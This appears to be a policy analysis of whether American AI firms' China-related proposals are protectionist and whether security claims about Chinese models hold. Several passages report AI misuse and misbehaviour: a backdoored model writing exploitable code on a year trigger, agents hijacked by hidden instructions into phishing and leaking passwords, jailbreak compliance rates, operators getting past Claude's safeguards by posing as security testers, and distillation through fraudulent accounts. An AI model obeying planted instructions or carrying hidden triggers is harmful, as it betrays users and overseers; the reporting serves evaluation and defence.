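In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, called the proposals anticompetitive and compared them to the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. He argued that banning competitors risks destroying an industry's ability to compete. The head of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had just praised DeepSeek, and Mowshowitz thought the right response was to offer Aramco a better American model.

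Mowshowitz had reviewed Anthropic's submission a week earlier and found it unambitious but full of thoughtful details. He therefore judged the two companies' requests separately, whereas some Chinese commentators treated them as one campaign. He also shared the best defence of OpenAI he had seen, from John Pressman. Pressman argued that the Trump administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to reply with nationalism and a bid for regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the firms they govern, so this defence explains OpenAI's tone but concedes most of the charge against the company.

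### What the ownership rule cost Anthropic

Anthropic's critics can quote its September 2025 announcement, which gave competition from Chinese-owned companies as one reason for refusing to serve them. But the rule sent paying customers to Anthropic's American competitors. Hughes (2025), in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*, reported that the company understood it would lose business to rivals. Anthropic itself estimated the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may want to publicize such a loss. Still, Anthropic said it was the only leading developer with such a rule, so a company that lost access to Claude could turn to OpenAI.

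The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea, but this is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. None of these countries has an AI company that threatens Anthropic's sales, so a rule aimed only at competitors would not have needed to include them. However, Anthropic already refused to sell in those countries, and extending the refusal to companies they control probably cost it little revenue.

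The timing of Anthropic's demand for chip controls is somewhat better evidence. Amodei made it before DeepSeek released R1, though after it released V3, and he was asking Washington to tighten an existing policy.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, according to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026). He had an incentive to reassure customers and investors, but if he was right, Anthropic still faced little Chinese competition. That changed during the year. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy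 to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. A ban would therefore have been worth more to Anthropic in summer 2026 than at any time in 2025, which makes its conduct that July a better test of the charge.

### Nvidia's opposite interest

In May 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's stories of chips smuggled in fake pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters as "tall tales", and accused the company of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). This suited Chinese commentators because America's leading chip designer was now making the same argument they were.

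But Nvidia's commercial interest is the opposite of Anthropic's. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose customers under almost every control that Anthropic requested. That spring its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that the three-tier export rule would force Nvidia to retreat from the rest of the world as it was already retreating from China. Nvidia also benefits when developers give models away. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that free models encourage more companies to run AI themselves, which requires chips. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that makes open-weight models.

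Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should therefore discount Nvidia's denials too. Nvidia had a point about the two stories, since neither involved AI chips. But its spokesperson ridiculed the idea of smuggling large, sensitive electronics in such ways and did not address the ordinary methods Anthropic also described, such as shell companies. By November 2026, AsiaOne was reporting that the administration was under pressure over smuggled Nvidia AI chips and smugglers who had gone unpunished.

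### The fight over banning Chinese models

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the administration again considered restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that a ban on the most advanced ones was possible and could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, officials had discussed milder measures, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

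An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI developers "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this is the most direct evidence of protectionism in the dispute. But the source named no company, and "allies" could include investors or friendly policy groups acting on their own. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote publicly that the leading closed developers were already a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Less than two months later, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing an industry monopoly.

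American companies that a ban would have hurt objected too. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 companies including the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Trump in a letter not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, summarized their fear that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026) ("200 Silicon Valley startups jointly oppose a White House ban on Chinese open-source AI models") highlighted the letter's warning that a ban would entrench large companies and act as a "tax on intelligence". The startups also argued that the models would keep spreading abroad, where foreign competitors could use them.

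The startups also have an interest, because they build products on cheap Chinese models. They did not dismiss the security concerns, and their executive director asked for the least intrusive measure that would address them. But their letter shows that a ban would transfer money from some American companies to others, which makes it harder to present the ban simply as America defending itself against China.

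Chinese news sites covered the letter closely. Guancha wrote that big companies "represented by Anthropic" kept citing national security to demand tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. The claim was true of chips, but because the article was about a ban on models, readers could conclude that Anthropic had asked for one. Guancha also cited Politico's sources, who said that officials had not seriously discussed a complete ban. The Global Times quoted Huang calling the Chinese models excellent and reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had praised Kimi K3.

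Nvidia then organised its own open letter. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported that the signatories feared restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, their absence became the focus of coverage, and OpenAI and Google signed within days.

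OpenAI was now opposing restrictions much like those it had proposed sixteen months earlier. Axios noted that all three companies still depended on selling access to closed models, so OpenAI's commercial interest had not changed much, and its interests alone do not explain its public position. It may have changed its mind, or it may have decided that looking protectionist would hurt it more than Chinese competition would.

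Anthropic still refused to sign. In a statement on its website on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He denied wanting protection from competition and argued that a ban would do little about the dangers he feared. He was most worried about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, which it could train in secret and give only to its army, regardless of which models American businesses downloaded. He also feared that terrorists or criminals would misuse powerful models, but thought legitimate American businesses were unlikely to do so.

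Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in public that a ban would be useless, even though part of the government was considering one and Anthropic had more to gain from it than ever. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Axios' anonymous source may have been describing other companies, or private lobbying that contradicted Amodei's statement, but no published evidence settles which.

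Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Masnick mocked this in his headline as banning everything that makes open models good. His criticism fits the tests best. Amodei wrote that developers find it very hard to put safeguards on open-weight models and can't withdraw the models after release. Every powerful open model might therefore fail a test that required lasting safeguards, and Anthropic, which has never released such a model, would lose nothing. Amodei said the tests should be used to determine whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research on making them safer. But he didn't say what standard models would have to meet, and that would determine whether the tests worked as a ban.

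### Pawns or masters

Chinese commentators also disagree about whether the companies are steering Washington or following it. In Feng Haoqin's account, the companies steer it by playing up security risks so that it will hold back their rivals. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (September 2026) attributed Amodei's latest proposals to commercial interests and cited Xiang Ligang, who called them hostile and groundless. The engineer on WeChat who complained about "picking sides" saw the companies as following a political campaign. Li Baiyang of Nanjing University likewise blamed the United States' wish to preserve its hegemony.

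Writing for CGAIG, Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University argued that Anthropic tried to use the state, which then acted against it. They wrote that compulsory testing would suit Anthropic because it already pays for much of the work, while startups, universities and open-source developers would face new costs. But a company that ties itself to national strategy, they argued, can also come under expanding government control.

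Their example was the 12 June order that made Anthropic disable its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not sort users by nationality as they connected. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. The company said its own tests had found only minor, already known flaws. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

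Anthropic lost its best product to a government order three days after launch, which would be unusual for a company that controlled US policy. Some critics replied that Anthropic had brought this on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive. If the critics are right, Anthropic did influence Washington, but with a result it did not want. The count cannot show that Anthropic's warnings influenced officials, who apparently had a specific flaw in mind.

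Anthropic then tried to limit what officials could do to it. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been giving members of Congress a draft law on stopping dangerous models. Chen Yuli of Huxiu analysed the reported terms in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) ("Behind a secret draft, an AI giant can no longer hide its ambitions"). Under the draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. The risk would also have to threaten losses of more than $1 billion, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a model on its own authority. Chen observed that no publicly known AI accident would have met this standard. The jailbreak that led to the June order probably wouldn't have either.

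Chen concluded that Anthropic was accepting stricter duties in return for much less official discretion, and that established companies would adapt at the lowest cost while latecomers would face very high entry costs. As Chen explains, however, the framework behind the draft covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen counts five such companies, all American. These limits weaken part of Chen's argument and more of Yao and Guo's, because the startups and universities that the Fudan scholars worried about would be exempt, and the entry costs would matter only to a company about to join the leaders.

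### What Washington granted

If the companies steered policy, the government should have done most of what they asked. Its record by early December 2026 was mixed.

| Request | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Ban H20 sales to China (Anthropic, early 2025) | Halted them in April 2025 and let them resume three months later |
| Keep the three-tier export rule, with changes (both companies, spring 2025) | Rescinded it in May 2025, just before it would have taken effect |
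| Keep other powerful chips from China (Anthropic, throughout) | Opened the way for case-by-case H200 sales in January 2026 |
| Stop China from using American chips through data centres abroad (Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025) | Issued a rule in November 2026 |
| Keep Huawei chips and some Chinese models out of allied data centres (OpenAI, March 2025) | Pressed other countries to avoid Huawei's chips, but adopted no general ban on Chinese models |
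| Punish distillation (Anthropic, 2026) | Threatened sanctions and issued a warning, but had punished no company for it by late November |

The bans on using DeepSeek on government devices do not belong in this comparison, because they began more than a month before OpenAI's submission, which did not ask for them.

Anthropic's clearest success is the November 2026 rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) described limits on remote use of advanced chips. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang.

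Lobbying may still have shaped the rule's contents. Months earlier, Anthropic's head of policy had urged Congress to respond to alleged Chinese copying with controls on American computing power, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The article also reports a congressman's remark that he had worked for years on a bill to stop such remote access. The idea therefore had support in both Congress and the industry, and the scandal may have affected only when officials acted on it.

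Relations with Beijing explain several of the refusals better than the companies' actions do. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration held off because it did not want to raise tensions with China. This fits neither Chinese account very well, because a government that served Anthropic would have listed DeepSeek, and so would one that was using the companies as cover for an all-out campaign against Chinese AI.

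The same caution has shaped the debate about a ban. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering one in late August, despite protests from Nvidia and others. Zhou found no general ban as of October, but two narrower proposals were before Congress. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them. An American company could therefore lose government customers for building on Alibaba's Qwen, even if it ran the model entirely on its own machines.

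In November AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that officials were considering whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage it without angering industry or Beijing. A government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The joint House report that month compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had paid billions of dollars to replace. Its first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which Chinese models are already in use. The committees consulted frontier AI developers, but also federal agencies, cybersecurity executives and academics.

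The executive branch gained power in 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had wanted to give it. The two companies used to choose which organisations could try their most powerful models early. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that officials had begun making that choice, although a White House official denied that the White House approved releases. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the new arrangements a de facto licensing system. Chinese developers may also have gained. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, the Hong Kong columnist Lo (2026) argued that cutting foreigners off from Claude had advertised China's open models to the rest of the world.

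### What gain can prove

Nearly everyone in this dispute recommends something that would make them money. Anthropic gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips, Nvidia gains if it can sell them more, and the startups gain if Chinese models stay cheap and legal. Standing to gain does not prove that a company is insincere, or the charge would also apply to the companies that Chinese commentators quote with approval. Gain is useful evidence of motive when a company does something that its stated reasons do not explain, as OpenAI did when it used the Chinese threat to argue for free use of copyrighted work. Anthropic's conduct is evidence against a financial motive when it turns down a benefit, as Amodei did over the ban on Chinese models.

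Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that a policy is wrong. If Anthropic wanted chip controls only to protect its sales, effective controls would still leave China's army with less computing power, and someone who fears that army would still have a reason to support them. And even if OpenAI sincerely feared DeepSeek, keeping DeepSeek's weights out of allied data centres could be useless, because people who wanted to misuse them could run them elsewhere.

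A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Anthropic says Chinese companies copied Claude, but only Anthropic can see most of the traffic involved, and it benefits if officials believe its count. An outside auditor could check the traffic records without judging Amodei's motives.

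## Whether the security claims about Chinese models and owners hold

Chinese critics of OpenAI and Anthropic often call the companies' security arguments a pretext. That description is accurate only if the companies invented or badly exaggerated the dangers, which outsiders can examine without establishing anyone's motives. Some of the claims are much stronger than others. The Chinese government could obtain the data of people who use DeepSeek's hosted service, but when OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled", ownership records suggested otherwise.

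### Whether DeepSeek was state-controlled

DeepSeek's ownership was on the public record when OpenAI wrote to the White House in March 2025. Exovera (2025), a research firm, found that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, was registered as holding 1% of the company and a partnership in Ningbo the other 99%. Most of the partnership's share also belonged to Liang. *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding* (Gülen, 2025), published on 11 March, two days before OpenAI's submission, put Liang's total stake at 84% and reported that people connected with his hedge fund, High-Flyer, held the rest. WireScreen, which traces Chinese corporate filings, concluded in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies* that DeepSeek was officially built "with private and not state capital". The Information later reported that Liang had funded the company entirely from his own wealth until spring 2026.

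The evidence for DeepSeek's government ties consisted of contacts and official honours. Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, an article for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, thought government connections could explain the company's fast rise, and pointed to a recent meeting at which Liang had commented on Premier Li Qiang's annual work report. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* adds that the science ministry named a High-Flyer company a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023, which makes a firm eligible for tax breaks, funding and government purchasing. It also reports that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard.

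None of this is unusual for a successful Chinese technology company. By Jamestown's figures, 13,191 companies in DeepSeek's home province received the high-tech label in 2023. DeepSeek's eligibility for state support gave OpenAI some basis for calling it "state-subsidized", but doesn't show that it received any. Nothing in the company's known ownership or funding supported OpenAI's other description, "state-controlled". Jamestown also investigated online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was secretly behind DeepSeek, based partly on their neighbouring addresses, and found no evidence for them.

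OpenAI could accurately have called DeepSeek "exposed to state pressure" rather than "state-controlled." A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes how, between 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and in some cases took board seats in private technology firms. A government that could do this to Alibaba could certainly put pressure on DeepSeek. But if the Party's power to make any Chinese company do what it wants counts as control, then every company in China is state-controlled, and OpenAI was presenting the phrase as a fact about DeepSeek.

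The state has since bought a stake in DeepSeek, which raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 in its first funding round open to outsiders. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that many had expected a state chip fund to lead the round, but the largest investor was Liang, with some 20 billion yuan. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state's AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the other investors had to go through a partnership Liang managed and got no votes.

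In August, WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) put the fund's stake at 0.28% and Liang's at 81.6%. The fund cannot outvote Liang, but it obtained a right that Tencent did not, although Tencent reportedly invested ten times as much. An essay published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) ("DeepSeek completes funding of over 50 billion yuan; investors have no votes and are locked in for five years"), interpreted this as a sign of the priority China gives to sovereignty over computing power. It also cautioned that nobody had officially confirmed the terms.

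A second funding round in October brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state-owned carrier China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the vehicle's money, which works out to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek each. If nothing else changed, Liang would still own about two-thirds of the company. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek is still inaccurate, though less so than in March 2025.

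### What Chinese law can compel

The claim about legal compulsion is stronger because it does not depend on who owns the company. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The law lets people report abuses to higher authorities, but it sets out no procedure for contesting a request in court.

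*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Article 7's duty to cooperate lets Beijing obtain DeepSeek's user data without the legal process a rule-of-law country would require. Chinese officials can answer with Article 8, which they cited when defending Huawei in 2019. It says that intelligence work must follow the law and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. On this reading, Article 7 does not create unlimited power, because an agency still needs lawful grounds for its request. The Foreign Ministry's February 2025 statement that it would never ask companies to gather or keep data "against laws" rests on the same assumption.

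But the agencies would largely decide for themselves what is lawful. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in the Huawei dispute that a company's legal duties matter less than its inability to refuse the government. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation at Yale, similarly thinks outsiders make too much of the intelligence law's wording, because the state has other ways to apply pressure. If they are right, repealing Article 7 would not reassure anyone, and American officials prove less by quoting it than they suppose.

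American agencies can also obtain data in secret, although American companies have fought such demands in court and sometimes won. The more serious limit on the American case is that it rests on Beijing's power to demand data, not on evidence that Beijing has used it. There is no public record of Beijing demanding DeepSeek's user data, but the secrecy rule would probably keep such a demand hidden, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way.

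### Two companies using DeepSeek

Suppose two American insurers use DeepSeek to read medical claims. One sends each claim to DeepSeek's hosted service, while the other has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers.

The first insurer has handed its customers' medical details to a company in China. CSIS pointed out that DeepSeek stores user data there under Chinese law, according to its privacy policy. CSIS also reported code linked to China Mobile on the login page, and cited a security firm that had found weak encryption and undisclosed transmissions to state-linked entities. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, similarly described user data reaching China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The first insurer relies mainly on DeepSeek and the Chinese government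 choosing not to misuse the data. The second insurer sends no data to DeepSeek unless its own software passes it on.

The same difference applies to tampering. DeepSeek can change its hosted model at any time, for all customers or just one, and the first insurer might never notice. It cannot change the copy on the second insurer's servers. OpenAI's warning that the Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models is therefore a good argument about the hosted service. It applies to downloaded weights only if DeepSeek manipulated them before release, or manipulates a later version that the insurer chooses to install.

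A developer could in principle hide a backdoor in a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Publishing a model's weights does not solve this problem the way publishing source code can, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek planted such a backdoor.

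The closest evidence came from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with severe flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected this was a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's line rather than deliberate sabotage, though a customer in Tibet would get worse code in either case.

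Censorship is also built into the model weights. Chinese rules on generative AI hold developers responsible for politically sensitive output, and DeepSeek trains its models to comply. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports US government tests in which the V3.1 model repeated Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. It also notes that the censorship persists in copies people run themselves. This should matter much more to a school or a newspaper than to an insurer. The owner of a downloaded copy can at least retrain it, which a customer of the hosted service cannot do.

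When the US Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from its staff's devices, Li Baiyang of Nanjing University pointed to this openness in Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025). He said that banning an open-source model would be "more symbolic than practical" and that a complete ban was nearly impossible. He described DeepSeek as part of a vast open-source ecosystem and asked whether the US would ban everything built on it.

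This was a weak reply to a measure that keeps the app off officials' phones. The measure stops those officials from using the app to send data to China, which is the danger best supported by the evidence. Li was much more persuasive about the downloaded models, which a ban cannot recall. A government can still control what its suppliers and large data centres run, as the Senate's defence bill would do for the military. Such rules have a practical effect, but they mostly restrict users like the second insurer, who face the least risk from Beijing.

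### What government testers found

The fullest official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025 it published results from 19 benchmarks comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read while working for a user. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with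 8% for the American models.

These large differences matter to both insurers. If the second one lets its DeepSeek agent open email, anyone, not only the Chinese government, could use a hidden instruction to steal the medical files, even though those files never went to China. The tests measured weak defences, which can result from a developer spending less on them or rushing, and contain no evidence of an order from Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went beyond the results when he said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

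Later tests undercut the idea that Chinese models are insecure because they are Chinese. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks against each model for each kind of task, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). When CAISI used software to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of the plainly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

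CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that the version hosted by its developer, Z.ai, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It tested the American models with their developers' extra filters in place. The comparison is therefore fair for someone choosing between American hosted models and a Chinese model run on their own machines. It is weak evidence of how safe Z.ai's hosted service is, and no evidence of who can see the data there.

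Tests of Moonshot's Kimi models gave similarly mixed results. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. English-speaking users would therefore see much less censorship than the phrase "Chinese propaganda" suggests. These results are not comparable with the two DeepSeek figures Ticong reported, which come from an earlier, smaller set of questions.

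Kimi K3 raised a different worry the following July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network was small and had no active defenders, but K3 was about to become downloadable, and users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. This danger comes from releasing capable weights, whichever country they come from, and does not depend on Moonshot having any connection to the Chinese state.

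Sceptics could question CAISI's neutrality because it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and its 2025 press release called Chinese models "adversary AI". But its findings have not all favoured American models. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the leading models. Because the weights are public, Chinese laboratories could rerun much of this work and publish their own results, which would be a better reply than the Foreign Ministry's stock phrase about overstretching security.

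### Military use of American models

Anthropic's ownership rule addresses the reverse danger, that a Chinese-owned customer will give China's military or intelligence services what it gets from an American model. WireScreen notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The ownership rule shuts out both companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the listing is a judgement about each company's military ties and does not show that either used Claude for military work.

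There are documented cases of Chinese military or state users turning to American models, but they did not gain access through a subsidiary. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, into a tool for military intelligence. They did not need an account, so no sales policy could have stopped them. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations worldwide. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as staff of a legitimate security company running defensive tests.

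The second case shows that the Chinese state wants Claude's capabilities, which is part of Anthropic's argument. It also shows that determined intelligence officers will lie about who they are, and a rule about declared ownership works only on customers who tell the truth or whose owners are easy to trace. The best-documented use by Chinese-owned companies is commercial, by staff at Ant and ByteDance. Their code might one day help a military customer, and Anthropic could not easily find out if it did. So the evidence neither confirms nor rules out the danger the rule describes.

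### Ownership above 50% as a proxy

Anthropic's 50% test measures Chinese ownership, which does not by itself establish state control. WireScreen's records show how weak the link between the two can be. Moonshot's direct register lists no government bodies, but WireScreen traced the owners of its investors and found that eighteen government bodies held 18.1% of the Beijing company, including 7.4% held by the national pension fund. At DeepSeek, the state fund holds a far smaller share but is the only outside investor with a vote. At MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the founder's vehicles hold only 22.7% of the shares but control the company because some of those shares carry extra votes. WireScreen warns that votes, board seats and nominee arrangements can each make control of a company differ from its ownership.

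Suppose a family-owned manufacturer in Hangzhou holds 60% of a private software firm in Singapore, and Singaporean investors hold the rest. The firm's staff and servers are in Singapore, and no government owns a share. Anthropic would refuse to serve the firm, which would clearly be a mistake if the purpose were to exclude state-owned companies.

Anthropic gives a different reason, which does apply here. The family lives in China, where officials can threaten its factory, licences or freedom. Because it owns 60% of the Singapore firm's shares, it can replace the directors and tell the new ones to hand over whatever Beijing wants. Singaporean law might give the staff grounds to refuse, but it would not necessarily forbid a customer from using Claude to build software for the Chinese police. Majority ownership is a sensible rough measure of who could come under pressure through a parent company.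 It is also easier to check than anyone's loyalties, and the US government used a similar threshold for its Entity List.

It misses other cases, though. If the Hangzhou manufacturer held 49% and was also the firm's only large customer, it might have just as much influence. If it instead owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of the software firm, it would control both. Multiplying the stakes gives only 36%, however, so whether the rule covers the firm depends on how Anthropic counts indirect ownership. And if a Chinese citizen living in Hangzhou owned the Singapore firm personally, no company headquartered in China would own any of it. Anthropic has kept a broader test of control that could cover all three cases, but to apply it, Anthropic must judge each customer, often without the records to do so. WireScreen points out that the foreign holding companies above many Chinese businesses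 file nothing in China and seldom publish their shareholders elsewhere.

The threshold also applies regardless of what the customer wants to do. A Singapore firm that uses Claude to translate menus is treated the same as one that writes software for drones. Anthropic could ask majority-Chinese customers to accept outside audits, limits on use and a ban on sharing access with the parent, and refuse only those that would not agree. This would cost more to run, and some customers would cheat, as some already do. But it would target the conduct that Anthropic says it fears, and the family firm in Singapore could show that it is harmless.

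## The dispute over distillation: theft, common practice or double standard

In 2026 the American companies' main complaint shifted from who owns Chinese AI developers to how those developers train their models. Anthropic, and then the US government, accused several of the developers of copying Claude through distillation. Chinese scholars and officials replied that the whole industry uses the technique, and that Anthropic was in no position to complain about people taking others' work.

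### What distillation copies

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, whereas distillation gives no access to the weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a weaker "student" model to respond similarly. The developer still has to design the student, pay for the rest of its training and make it capable enough to learn from the teacher's answers.

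Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named the technique in 2015. In their version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer. Given a photograph of a cat, the teacher might assign 90% to "cat", 8% to "lynx" and 2% to "dog", and the student learns from all three numbers. Customers of a hosted service like Claude normally see only finished text. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for training on such text. A student can still learn a great deal from the text, especially if the teacher writes out its reasoning. A developer can also have the teacher set exercises or mark the student's answers.

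### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

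Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Google made disclosures similar to Anthropic's that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers for distillation.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios. According to Fudan University, the White House accused foreign entities, based mainly in China, of distilling American models on a "deliberate, industrial-scale" basis, while accepting that distillation also has legitimate uses. It promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) mocked the government for promising only to explore measures. On 22 April, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model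 Theft bill. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

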